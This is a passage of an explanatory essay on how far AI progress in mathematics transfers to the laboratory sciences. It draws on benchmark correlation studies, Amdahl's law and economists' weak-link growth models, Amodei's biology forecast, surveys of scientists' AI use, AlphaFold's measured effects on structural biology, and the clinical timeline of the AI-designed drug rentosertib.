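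The physicists worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand and got long, messy expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then spent about 12 hours on the problem, reached the same formula and proved it. The formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard way to build amplitudes for many gluons from those for fewer. The model did the step the physicists were stuck on, after they had chosen the problem and done the groundwork.

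The larger result came in October and concerned quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force. Physicists have tested the theory in particle accelerators for decades, but nobody had proved that its equations define a consistent mathematical object. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced such a proof, along with a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The company called the manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to each organise a group to make sense of a result.

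Both are mathematical questions within a theory that physicists already accept, so a model can answer them by reasoning alone, and the answers can be checked like any other proof. The evidence from physics therefore shows that skill at proofs carries over to the mathematical part of an empirical science, but not that it carries over to deciding which theory is true.

### Chemistry and biology without a laboratory

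The evidence is thinner for chemistry and biology. One often-repeated example is Google's Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents that proposes and ranks hypotheses. According to R&D World, Google says the system took two days to produce a top-ranked hypothesis matching a mechanism that a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing.

The result is impressive, but comparing two days with several years is misleading because much of the team's time presumably went into experiments. Google could call the hypothesis correct only because the team had done those experiments. Without them, it would have been a promising guess at the top of a list. People had also found the puzzle and decided it was worth solving.

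OpenAI's own case studies with GPT-5, a model from 2025, look similar. OpenAI lists four ways the model helped researchers in fields from biology to astronomy: combining known results in a new way, reviewing literature, speeding up hard calculations, and proving unsolved propositions. Only a proof completes a piece of research by itself; the other three shorten a stage of it.

Literature review is probably the most transferable of these skills. Bubeck describes how a model answered an Erdős problem marked as open by finding the solution in a paper from an unrelated field, whose author used different terms and apparently didn't know of the connection. A systematic search then turned up published solutions to ten such problems. When Bubeck announced this, many people thought the model had solved the problems itself, and he concedes in the podcast that the tweet became "infamous". The model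 still had to recognise the same idea in two different vocabularies. That skill has little to do with proofs, and it could help biologists and chemists, who can't read everything in their own fields.

### What benchmark scores can and can't show

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions for AI models, so researchers can use them to compare many models across many fields. In late 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which analysed how scores on different benchmarks are correlated. It used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

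One weighted sum of the benchmark scores, in which every benchmark had a positive weight, captured about half of the variation. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in physics, chemistry and biology, had a weight of 0.30, and a mock version of an American high school mathematics contest had 0.28. FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, had 0.25 for its ordinary tiers and 0.19 for its hardest. So models that do well on science questions also tend to do well in mathematics contests, and somewhat less reliably on research mathematics. The hardest tier may have a lower weight partly because most models of the time could solve very few of its problems, so their scores hardly differed.

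A common factor like this does not show that learning mathematics improves a model's chemistry. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Models likewise improve over time as developers train them with more computing power and data. Epoch AI warns that comparing models across long periods inflates the correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

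Epoch's analysis distinguishes two explanations for why scores in different fields rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so whatever improves it helps in every field. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and the scores rise together only because companies pay to improve each one. Each of Bubeck's two reasons fits a different explanation. If careful reasoning learned from proofs improves a model's work in biology, the world is at least partly deep. If OpenAI applies the same general training methods to each field in turn, the world could be entirely contingent, and progress in each field would have to wait for its own data and its own way of scoring answers.

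Epoch found slight evidence for the contingent view. After the general factor, the next largest component separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches Anthropic's known priorities. Epoch reads this as a sign that strength in one area did not automatically produce strength in the others. A year later, Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may have invested in mathematics in the meantime, or its general improvements may have made Claude better at mathematics without specific investment. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know what went into the training.

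Studies also disagree on how many factors lie behind model scores. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one of which found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and the other a single factor.

A direct test would give one of two copies of a model extra training in proofs, then compare the copies on biology problems that neither had seen. Epoch proposes a test that outsiders could run, in which they find a benchmark for something unusual and check whether scores on it follow the general factor. But nobody outside the companies knows what counts as unusual for a given model.

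Raw scores are a poor guide to whether AI is advancing as fast in the sciences as in mathematics. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 40.3% of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers, then a record. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions ranging from mathematics and natural science to the humanities. Leading models often scored below 10% on it in early 2025, and *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had passed 40% by June 2026. Models have improved further since. But a single score across all subjects can hide a lag in one of them, such as chemistry. Separate scores for each subject would also be hard to compare, because *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size. Ten points on a mathematics test may not represent the same amount of progress as ten points on a biology test.

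Exams like these also contain only questions that someone has already answered. A high score shows that a model knows a good deal of chemistry, but not whether it can make new discoveries.

### Problems that people have already stated well

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that this gap between answering and discovering is built into current systems and that more scale will not close it. Their claim is about the natural sciences, and they don't dispute that AI can work autonomously in mathematics. They accept that AI is already a useful "co-scientist" but say it succeeds in the natural sciences when people have stated the problem well, fixed the constraints and defined what counts as success. The same was true of the mathematical questions that AI settled in 2026.

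Bisht and colleagues' running example is the search for a solid material that could replace the liquid in lithium batteries. The material must conduct ions well, stay stable where it touches the electrodes, and be practical to manufacture. No single, easily computed number covers all these requirements. Existing systems can propose materials optimised for any property a user names, but the user still has to judge which property is currently holding the field back.

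Another obstacle is that published papers leave out much of what experimenters know, such as which recipes fail, which suppliers' chemicals behave oddly, and which materials several groups have quietly given up on. A published recipe, unlike a published proof, may not work without such knowledge. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on previously unpublished failed reactions beat experienced chemists at predicting the conditions for making new compounds. This result supports their diagnosis, but it also suggests a fairly ordinary remedy, which is for laboratories to record their failures.

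Their most interesting claim is that AI models lean towards consensus. Companies tune models on human preferences, which pulls the answers towards what the raters already believe. In an experiment by Bisht and colleagues, 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses when asked for ideas in two natural sciences. They warn that a statistical model would probably have discarded Dan Shechtman's 1982 observation of a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out. Shechtman faced years of hostility before eventually winning a Nobel Prize.

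That last point is a guess about what a model would do, and there are counterexamples in mathematics. One is OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that experts' belief in the conjecture probably limited human progress on it. AI also went against what most experts expected on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

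In both cases, however, anyone who doubted the model could check the proof. A scientist has no comparable way to check a model's proposal for an unfashionable battery material before deciding whether to spend a year on it. A bias towards consensus does more damage in materials science than in mathematics, because wrong but unpopular ideas take much more work to rule out.

Bisht and colleagues also report a result that partly counts against their argument, from other researchers' comparison of AI systems on scientific tasks. The underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding software (search tools, memory, agents that criticise one another) for only 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues conclude that better software around the model won't repair its faults. But if the model's own reasoning matters that much, training that improves it should help in the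 sciences too, which is roughly what Bubeck hopes proofs will do.

Even with better reasoning, the battery chemists would still face slow checks. Bisht and colleagues note that a standard quantum-mechanical calculation of whether a material is stable takes hours and gives only an approximate answer. Trying to make the material can take months, and chemists must then interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

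## How far a field speeds up when only the thinking gets faster

If AI did all the battery chemists' thinking instantly, the time saved would depend on how they divide their time now, and a short formula gives the amount.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that several processors can share. The formula that carries his name works for any job whose steps follow one another. Call p the share of the time that speeds up, and s the factor by which it speeds up. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p, and the rest now takes p/s. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

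*S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Suppose AI makes thinking 100 times faster. A field where thinking takes 90% of the time (p = 0.9) speeds up by 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2 times. A field where thinking takes 30% of the time speeds up by 1/(0.7 + 0.003), or about 1.42 times. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise these figures only to 10 and 1.43, because the limit, 1/(1 − p), depends only on p.

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (November 2025), the turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy applied Amdahl's law to whole fields. He sorts what holds research back into deep thinking, routine labour, experiments and data, equipment and capital, and checking by reviewers and regulators. AI mainly speeds up the first two. He supposes that these make up perhaps 90% of what limits pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speed-up. For commercial aviation he estimates about 30%, which limits the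 speed-up to 1.4 times, because manufacturers must still build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and set up factories. He gives no figure for drugs, but says that AI might design candidates in hours and that getting them to patients will take years.

These percentages are guesses. Duraisamy measured none of them, and he calls the analysis simplistic himself, since removing one obstacle may shrink another.

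Events since then are loosely consistent with his guess for mathematics, since the fourfold rise in Pagel's count of famous problems solved is well below the tenfold ceiling. But this is a weak check, because Amdahl's law describes how much faster a single job can finish. OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, and a company that runs thousands of jobs at once can multiply its results without finishing any one of them sooner.

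The share p is also harder to measure than it looks, because some thinking happens while other work is under way. A biologist might read papers while cells grow, and thinking faster during that wait saves no time. So p should include only the hours when the rest of the work can't continue until someone works out what to do.

### The economists' version

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, but a real laboratory has some freedom to change them. Its members can think harder about which compounds to make and then make fewer of them. Economists describe this freedom with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0, buyers use the inputs in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. When σ is large, one input easily replaces the other, like two brands of petrol. When σ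 is below 1, the scarce input limits output however plentiful the other becomes. The economist Charles Jones calls the tasks in short supply "weak links".

Suppose an input accounts for a share *a* of all costs, and its supply becomes unlimited while everything else stays as it was. If σ is below 1, output grows by the factor

*(1 − a)^(σ/(σ − 1))*

The formula follows from the way economists combine inputs. They raise each input to the power (σ − 1)/σ, add the results weighted by cost share, and then undo the power. When σ is below 1, the power is negative, so an infinite input contributes zero to the sum. That leaves the other inputs, with a combined weight of 1 − a, and undoing the power gives the formula. When σ is 1 or above, an infinite input makes output infinite.

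At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, and the factor becomes 1/(1 − a). This is Amdahl's limit, with a share of cost in place of a share of time. If the input grows by a finite factor s, the same sum gives 1/((1 − a) + a/s), which is Amdahl's law.

| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

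The forecast therefore depends heavily on σ for a field that is mostly thinking, and much less for one that is mostly experiments, where the gain is small at every value of σ that economists usually consider.

The best evidence on σ in research is a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which Jones cites in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). It covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and σ was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. But the study looked at how different people combine in research teams, and σ could well differ when the question is how far good thinking can replace a missing experiment.

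Benjamin Jones also lets a laboratory reallocate its budget, which raises the gains. Suppose machines take a third of the research budget, σ is 0.5, and the machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. With all else fixed, research would go 1.5 times as fast. Spending the freed third of the budget on the remaining tasks would multiply the speed by 1.5 again, for a total gain of 2.25 times. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, because the rest need microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, the total gain falls to 1.44 times.

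Larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of these tasks, in addition to those machines already do, research could go at most four times as fast. If they took over 90%, it could go at most 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require them to take over about half, however productive they were.

This model limits a laboratory's budget but not its time, so it fits work that the laboratory can buy more of and run in parallel. Amdahl's law fits steps that have to wait for one another, as when an experiment can't start until its mice have aged, however many mice the laboratory buys.

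### Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model economic growth with weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Every product requires many tasks, with σ set at 0.3. People or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. New ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for research that produces more ideas. This loop speeds up growth, but the tasks that people still do hold it back.

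The two economists fitted the model to American data since 1950. Nobody had recorded which tasks machines did in which year, so they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. From these estimates and official statistics, the economists concluded that machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points.

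They rightly call the ChatGPT step a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap for private business as a whole would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

In one scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would be with steady growth of 2% a year. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% a year in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

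The figures have changed between versions, but by far less than the gap between the two scenarios. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote an earlier version in which income is 19% above trend after 40 years. In Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the extra income by 2060 is about 15%, and growth in the fast scenario reaches 13% by 2040.

The gap comes almost entirely from one rate, which is how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks. Call it x. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback loop with a number Φ, which in their calibration is roughly

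*Φ = (0.5% + 1.43x) / 3%*

Here 0.5% is the yearly improvement of people at their own tasks, 3% is the past growth of total output, and 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ). If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes, and if it is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. In the historical scenario x is 1.7% a year and Φ is just under 1. In the computer scenario x is 4% and Φ is about 2. Φ reaches 1 when x is about 1.75%, so the historical scenario is almost exactly at the threshold. Even with Φ at 2, growth wouldn't explode suddenly, because the economy in the model takes about 40 years to work through its weak links.

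None of these figures is for a particular science. The model assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else, so a field such as mathematics can't speed up more than the economy as a whole. Slow total growth can also hide faster progress in some fields. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) accepts Jones's projection of slow growth but suggests that AI might still speed up research on cancer and other diseases.

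### Amodei's forecast for biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the five to ten years after "powerful AI" exists, a speed-up of about ten times. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can direct laboratory work. He thought such a system might arrive as early as 2026.

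He had considered the bottlenecks, and his essay lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are chaotic or so complex that even a superb intelligence could predict them only slightly better.
- People impose limits, through laws, clinical trial rules and their own habits.
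- The laws of physics are absolute.

Amodei expects the limits other than physical law to loosen over time, as AI finds ways around them. But he thinks 100 years of progress in biology in one year is very unlikely, because some experiments have to be repeated and improved a certain number of times, and each round takes a minimum amount of time.

Under Amdahl's law, biology can speed up tenfold only if at least 90% of the time now spent on it shrinks almost to nothing. That is the share Duraisamy guessed for pure mathematics. Thinking is unlikely to take up 90% of biologists' time, and Amodei doesn't claim that it does. His forecast assumes that AI will also reduce the time that experiments take.

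### Whether AI can shorten the experiments too

Amodei mainly argues that better thinkers would choose better experiments and so need fewer. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool.

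If choosing experiments well cuts the number of successive experiments by a factor of k, the waiting time shrinks from 1 − p to (1 − p)/k. In a field where thinking takes 30% of the time and becomes 100 times faster, k = 3 would raise the overall speed-up from 1.4 to 4.2. A tenfold speed-up would require a k of about seven.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model allows an even larger speedup. They divide science into generating questions, ideas, designs and tests, and multiply the productivities of the four stages, so doubling any one doubles the result, even if testing stays as slow as before. This is a reasonable way to count quality, because if candidates are twice as likely to work, the same number of tests yields twice as many successes. But the gain is limited. If one candidate in ten already works, perfect choices can improve the yield only tenfold.

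The history of CRISPR is weaker evidence than it seems. We can list good ideas that came late, but nobody keeps a list of the equally plausible ideas that biologists tried promptly and that failed. The late successes therefore don't show how well a clever observer in 1990 could have predicted which ideas would work. Still, requiring a sevenfold reduction in rounds of experiments is not absurd in a field where many experiments fail for reasons that someone had already seen.

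Another reply is that laboratories can run experiments in parallel. Amodei thinks most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once. This case fits Benjamin Jones's model, in which the money saved on thinking buys more of everything else. Researchers in a field with 100 separate questions could answer all of them in the time it takes to answer one, if they had enough laboratories.

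Working in parallel can't shorten a chain of experiments that each depend on the last. At three months per mouse experiment, Amodei's five to ten years leave room for only 20 to 40 in a row. Clinical trials are slower. Amodei argues that a drug that works well could get through them in about a year, since trials are long mainly because most drugs barely work and researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. He points to the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19, which regulators approved in nine months. But those vaccines were tested during a pandemic, when enough volunteers caught the disease quickly to show whether they worked. A drug against ageing would take decades to show its effect, and Amodei admits that researchers would need some quicker signal.

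Simulation could replace some experiments altogether. The standard example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Duraisamy says that working out one shape used to take an entire doctoral thesis, while AlphaFold needs seconds. But the program learned from shapes that experimenters had already determined, which he estimates, very roughly, took 100,000 years of doctoral work. AI weather forecasts similarly depend on more than 50 years of simulators and sensor data. So simulation replaces experiments most readily where people have already done many of them, and in a new area someone has to gather the data first. Even then, the gain may be narrow. Benjamin Jones notes that AlphaFold, though fast at one important task, hasn't by itself made drug design much faster.

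A participant in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* argues that Amodei is too cautious, because AI could multiply the world's energy supply and make computers a million times more efficient, providing enough computing power to solve problems now out of reach. That may be true, but building power plants and chip factories on that scale is also slow physical work, so the bottleneck would move from the laboratory to construction.

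The most ambitious reply is that AI will automate whatever steps remain. There is now some evidence for this from AI research itself. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these estimates that the speed-up due to AI is 1.7-fold.

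Under Amdahl's law, a 1.7-fold speed-up means that AI must have shortened steps that used to take at least 41% of the time, which is a large share for a field that also runs experiments. The pace had surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of them had put the chance of such a pace in November below 4%.

They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They define this as when a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Each generation of AI would then help build a better one. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

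Even if they are right, in a field where thinking takes 30% of the time, a thousandfold better thinker would raise the speed-up only from 1.42 to 1.43. Automated AI research improves the thinking, which by then no longer limits biology. It helps biology a great deal only if the better AI also designs quicker experiments or runs robots that take over the laboratory work. AI research is easier to speed up than biology because its experiments run on computers and don't require waiting for anything to grow.

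A July 2026 economics post on the blog Bayesian Investor disputes Jones and Tonetti's forecasts. Its author expects at least 30% growth by 2040, because general-purpose robots should arrive around 2030. After that, the author argues, σ will hardly matter because human labour will no longer be the weak link. This reasoning is sound and consistent with Jones and Tonetti's own model, in which growth explodes once machines can do everything. But robots may not arrive that soon, and they would remove only the weak links that consist of human labour. In a biology laboratory, robots could feed the mice all night, but a three-month experiment would still take three months.

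Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model uses a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks by a fixed rule, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Coey adds that the model has no digital workers and no way for AI to improve itself in particular, and that it uses past rates of idea production, which AI may change.

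The objection about bottlenecks is easier to answer than the objection about projecting the past forward. Firms have always had reason to automate their most expensive tasks, and the model's historical rate of automation already includes the results. But if the spread of AI since 2023 has raised x even slightly, the historical scenario crosses the threshold for explosive growth, and data that end in 2023 could not show it. Coey concedes that nobody has yet built the better model.

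Benjamin Jones argues that in many fields discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so a sudden improvement in AI would probably speed a field up more at first than later. This difficulty applies to every optimistic forecast.

### The number that would decide it

Each of the optimists' replies is a claim about what fraction of a project's current length its physical steps would still take if researchers chose them as well as possible, ran them in parallel where they could, and simulated whatever they could. If a discovery that now takes ten years would still need four years of successive experiments, the field can't go more than 2.5 times as fast, however good the AI. If it would need only one year, Amodei's factor of ten is possible.

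No one in this dispute measured that fraction for biology. Duraisamy guessed at something close to it, Amodei inferred a low value from a few famous discoveries, and Jones and Tonetti used an average over the whole economy. Benjamin Jones suggests starting by splitting real research into its tasks and having AI and people attempt each one. A benchmark called PaperBench did this in 2025 for 20 machine learning papers, with 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI at the time completed 21% of them, a score that is now well out of date.

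For biology, the tasks would also need to be timed. Researchers could take finished projects and record how long each experiment lasted and which later ones had to wait for it. This would identify the longest chain of dependent experiments, which more money or parallel work can't shorten. It is much harder to tell which of those experiments a better thinker would have skipped, because the records cover only what people tried. A more direct test is to compare how long the same kind of project takes in laboratories that use AI heavily and in similar ones that don't.

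## What AI has changed in the laboratory sciences so far

No trustworthy study has yet compared how long whole projects take in laboratories that use AI and in similar ones that don't. The best-known study that came close, set in a materials laboratory, was discredited in 2025. Researchers have relied on weaker evidence instead. They have asked scientists what AI does for them, counted what scientists type into chatbots, and studied a few fields in which AI suddenly made one step much easier.

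### What scientists report

In September 2026, Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science: Early Insights*, which includes a survey of 637 working scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), those who reported a net time saving estimated it at just under seven hours a week on average and used most of it for more research. In a 45-hour week, saving seven hours would let a person do about 18% more work.

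Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI use more than a quarter of the saved time to check its output. If the seven hours saved don't already account for this checking, the gain falls to about 13%.

The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% of the scientists and shrunk for about 25%. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards steps such as experiments and data collection. Amdahl's law predicts this for a field where mainly the thinking gets faster. A longer backlog doesn't necessarily mean that more good ideas are waiting, since many of the hypotheses may not be worth testing. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses.

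The burden of checking a model's output was heaviest in the health and life sciences, where it often requires wet-lab work. A researcher who wants to know what a predicted protein does still has to run the experiment.

These are people's estimates of their own time. Hall points out that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI.

Usage records show a similar pattern. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) classified more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), data analysis and writing dominated these sessions, and scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of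 research tasks that AI is least able to do, which includes most physical work.

Benjamin Jones, whose model of research budgets came up earlier, co-led the Anthropic study. His team estimated that in statistics and computer science, today's AI could roughly double research output, and that automating every non-physical step could multiply it by 15 or 16 at most. They present these as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, and they don't predict when either would happen.

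Of the scientists Liao and colleagues surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. This isn't surprising, because they had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers. A bigger worry is that all three studies come from companies that sell the tools, and outsiders can't examine the logs.

### Why protein structures were ready for AI

The evidence on AlphaFold is much better, because the data are public and the change was sudden.

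A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape by experiment takes months to years and costs $100,000 or more. Since the early 1970s, scientists have put the shapes they found into a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, and since the 1990s they have had to do so to publish. By the time of AlphaFold, the archive held around 130,000 different structures, which at $100,000 each comes to $13 billion of laboratory work.

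The failures cost money too. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) describes an industrial-scale American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017. Fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected ended up as structures in the archive.

AlphaFold also benefited from abundant sequence data and a regular test of predictions. Cheap DNA sequencing, which followed the genome project, had given biologists the amino acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as it evolves, so comparing the same protein across many species gives clues about which parts lie close together. Every two years since 1994, organisers have given competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters had just found but not yet released, then scored the predictions out of 100. Until 2016, the winning average rarely passed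 40. AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018 and nearly 90 in 2020, and the organisers had long treated 90 as equivalent to an experimental result.

The question was precise, the answer key was reliable, and there were many worked examples. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science work, gives much the same reasons for choosing the problem. Mathematics had all three too, but biologists needed about 50 years and billions of dollars to produce their worked examples, and nobody has produced them for most questions in biology.

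### What AlphaFold did to the experiments

In July 2021, Google DeepMind put 365,000 predicted protein structures online, and a year later the number had grown to more than 200 million. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, has described this as a billion years of doctoral work done in one year.

Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that structural biologists, who find protein shapes by experiment, kept working at the same rate or slightly faster after AlphaFold's release. They weren't just finishing old projects, because by early 2024 more than 60% of the new structures used data collected after the release. They also didn't move, on average, to proteins with low AlphaFold confidence scores.

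Some of this may be habit, since people with a rare skill like to keep using it. But the predictions are also less complete than the headlines suggested. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to give a protein's default shape. Drug designers usually want to know its shape when a particular molecule is bound to it, and finding that shape often still takes an experiment.

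The way people solved the structures did change. Most researchers use X-ray crystallography, in which they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and work backwards from the scattered rays to the shape. The last step is much easier if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers usually had to solve a protein with no relative of known shape without this shortcut. They used the shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for these proteins than for proteins with a known relative, and that gap has since fallen below ten. When researchers take the shortcut for a protein without a known relative, they now start from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

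Jedlička gives an example from malaria research. X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy had failed to reveal the structure of a protein that the parasite needs while it is inside the mosquito. A team then determined the structure by combining experiments with an AlphaFold prediction.

An easier method hasn't led to more structures, probably because AlphaFold speeds up the third stage of the work and researchers still have to grow the crystal.

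The effects on neighbouring fields were larger. Before AlphaFold, only 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a well-curated database had an experimental structure, so its predictions gave new information about the other 92%. Hill and Stein found that the number of papers about these previously unsolved proteins, excluding papers that report structures, rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers about the solved ones, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. For example, biologists studying fertilisation in zebrafish knew of a protein on the egg that sperm must recognise, but not how sperm recognise it. AlphaFold pointed to an obscure sperm protein called Tmem81, and the team confirmed its role in experiments.

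That effect is real, and it is probably the best-documented one AI has had on an experimental science. But the figure is relative, so it would look the same whether biologists did more research in total or simply moved from famous proteins to obscure ones.

Hill and Stein found no such rise in early drug research, where chemists test whether small molecules stick to a protein. Three years after the release, chemists were paying no more attention than before to proteins with newly predicted structures. The data are noisy and miss most of what drug companies do in private. Still, the result fits the idea that a drug project needs more than a protein's structure, and that somebody must first show that the protein matters in a disease.

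### Rentosertib

The drug that has gone furthest is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI both to pick targets and to design molecules. The disease is idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which the lungs scar and stiffen for no known reason. The drug blocks an enzyme called TNIK. These are the dates, by the company's account:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Search for a target begins | 2019 |
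| Company chooses the molecule to develop | February 2021 |
| First doses in healthy people | November 2021 |
| First patients in Phase 2a | mid-2023 |
| Phase 2a results in a journal | June 2025 |
| Phase 3 begins | July 2026 |
| First Phase 3 patient takes the drug | September 2026 |

AI did most of its work on the steps in the first two rows, which took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, and reports that the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The whole process would then take about 11 years, compared with the 10 to 15 that Hill and Stein give as typical. Even if the AI had found the target and the molecule in an afternoon, patients would get the drug only about a year and a half sooner.

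Hill and Stein describe a drug that was developed much faster without modern AI. Researchers published the shape of a key HIV enzyme in 1989, and regulators approved saquinavir, which blocks it, in 1995. Development was faster mainly because regulators set up faster reviews in response to the AIDS epidemic.

In the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals are due to take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site. The main measure is how fast they lose lung capacity, the volume of air a person can force out after a deep breath. Lung capacity declines slowly, so it takes a long trial to see whether the drug slows the decline.

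The earlier trial gives some reason for hope, but not much. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients, about 18 in each group, and its main purpose was to check safety. Many drugs that looked good at this stage have failed in Phase 3.

The usual figures for how AI-found drugs do in clinical trials come from a 2024 count by Jayatunga and colleagues. About 80 to 90% of the molecules passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, a rate well above the industry's historical average. About 40% passed Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, a rate close to the average. The Phase 2 figure is based on about ten drugs, so it would have halved if two of the successes had failed. It also predates most current AI models. If the pattern holds, AI has become good at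 designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, but not yet better at choosing which proteins to target, a choice that depends on biology nobody has worked out.

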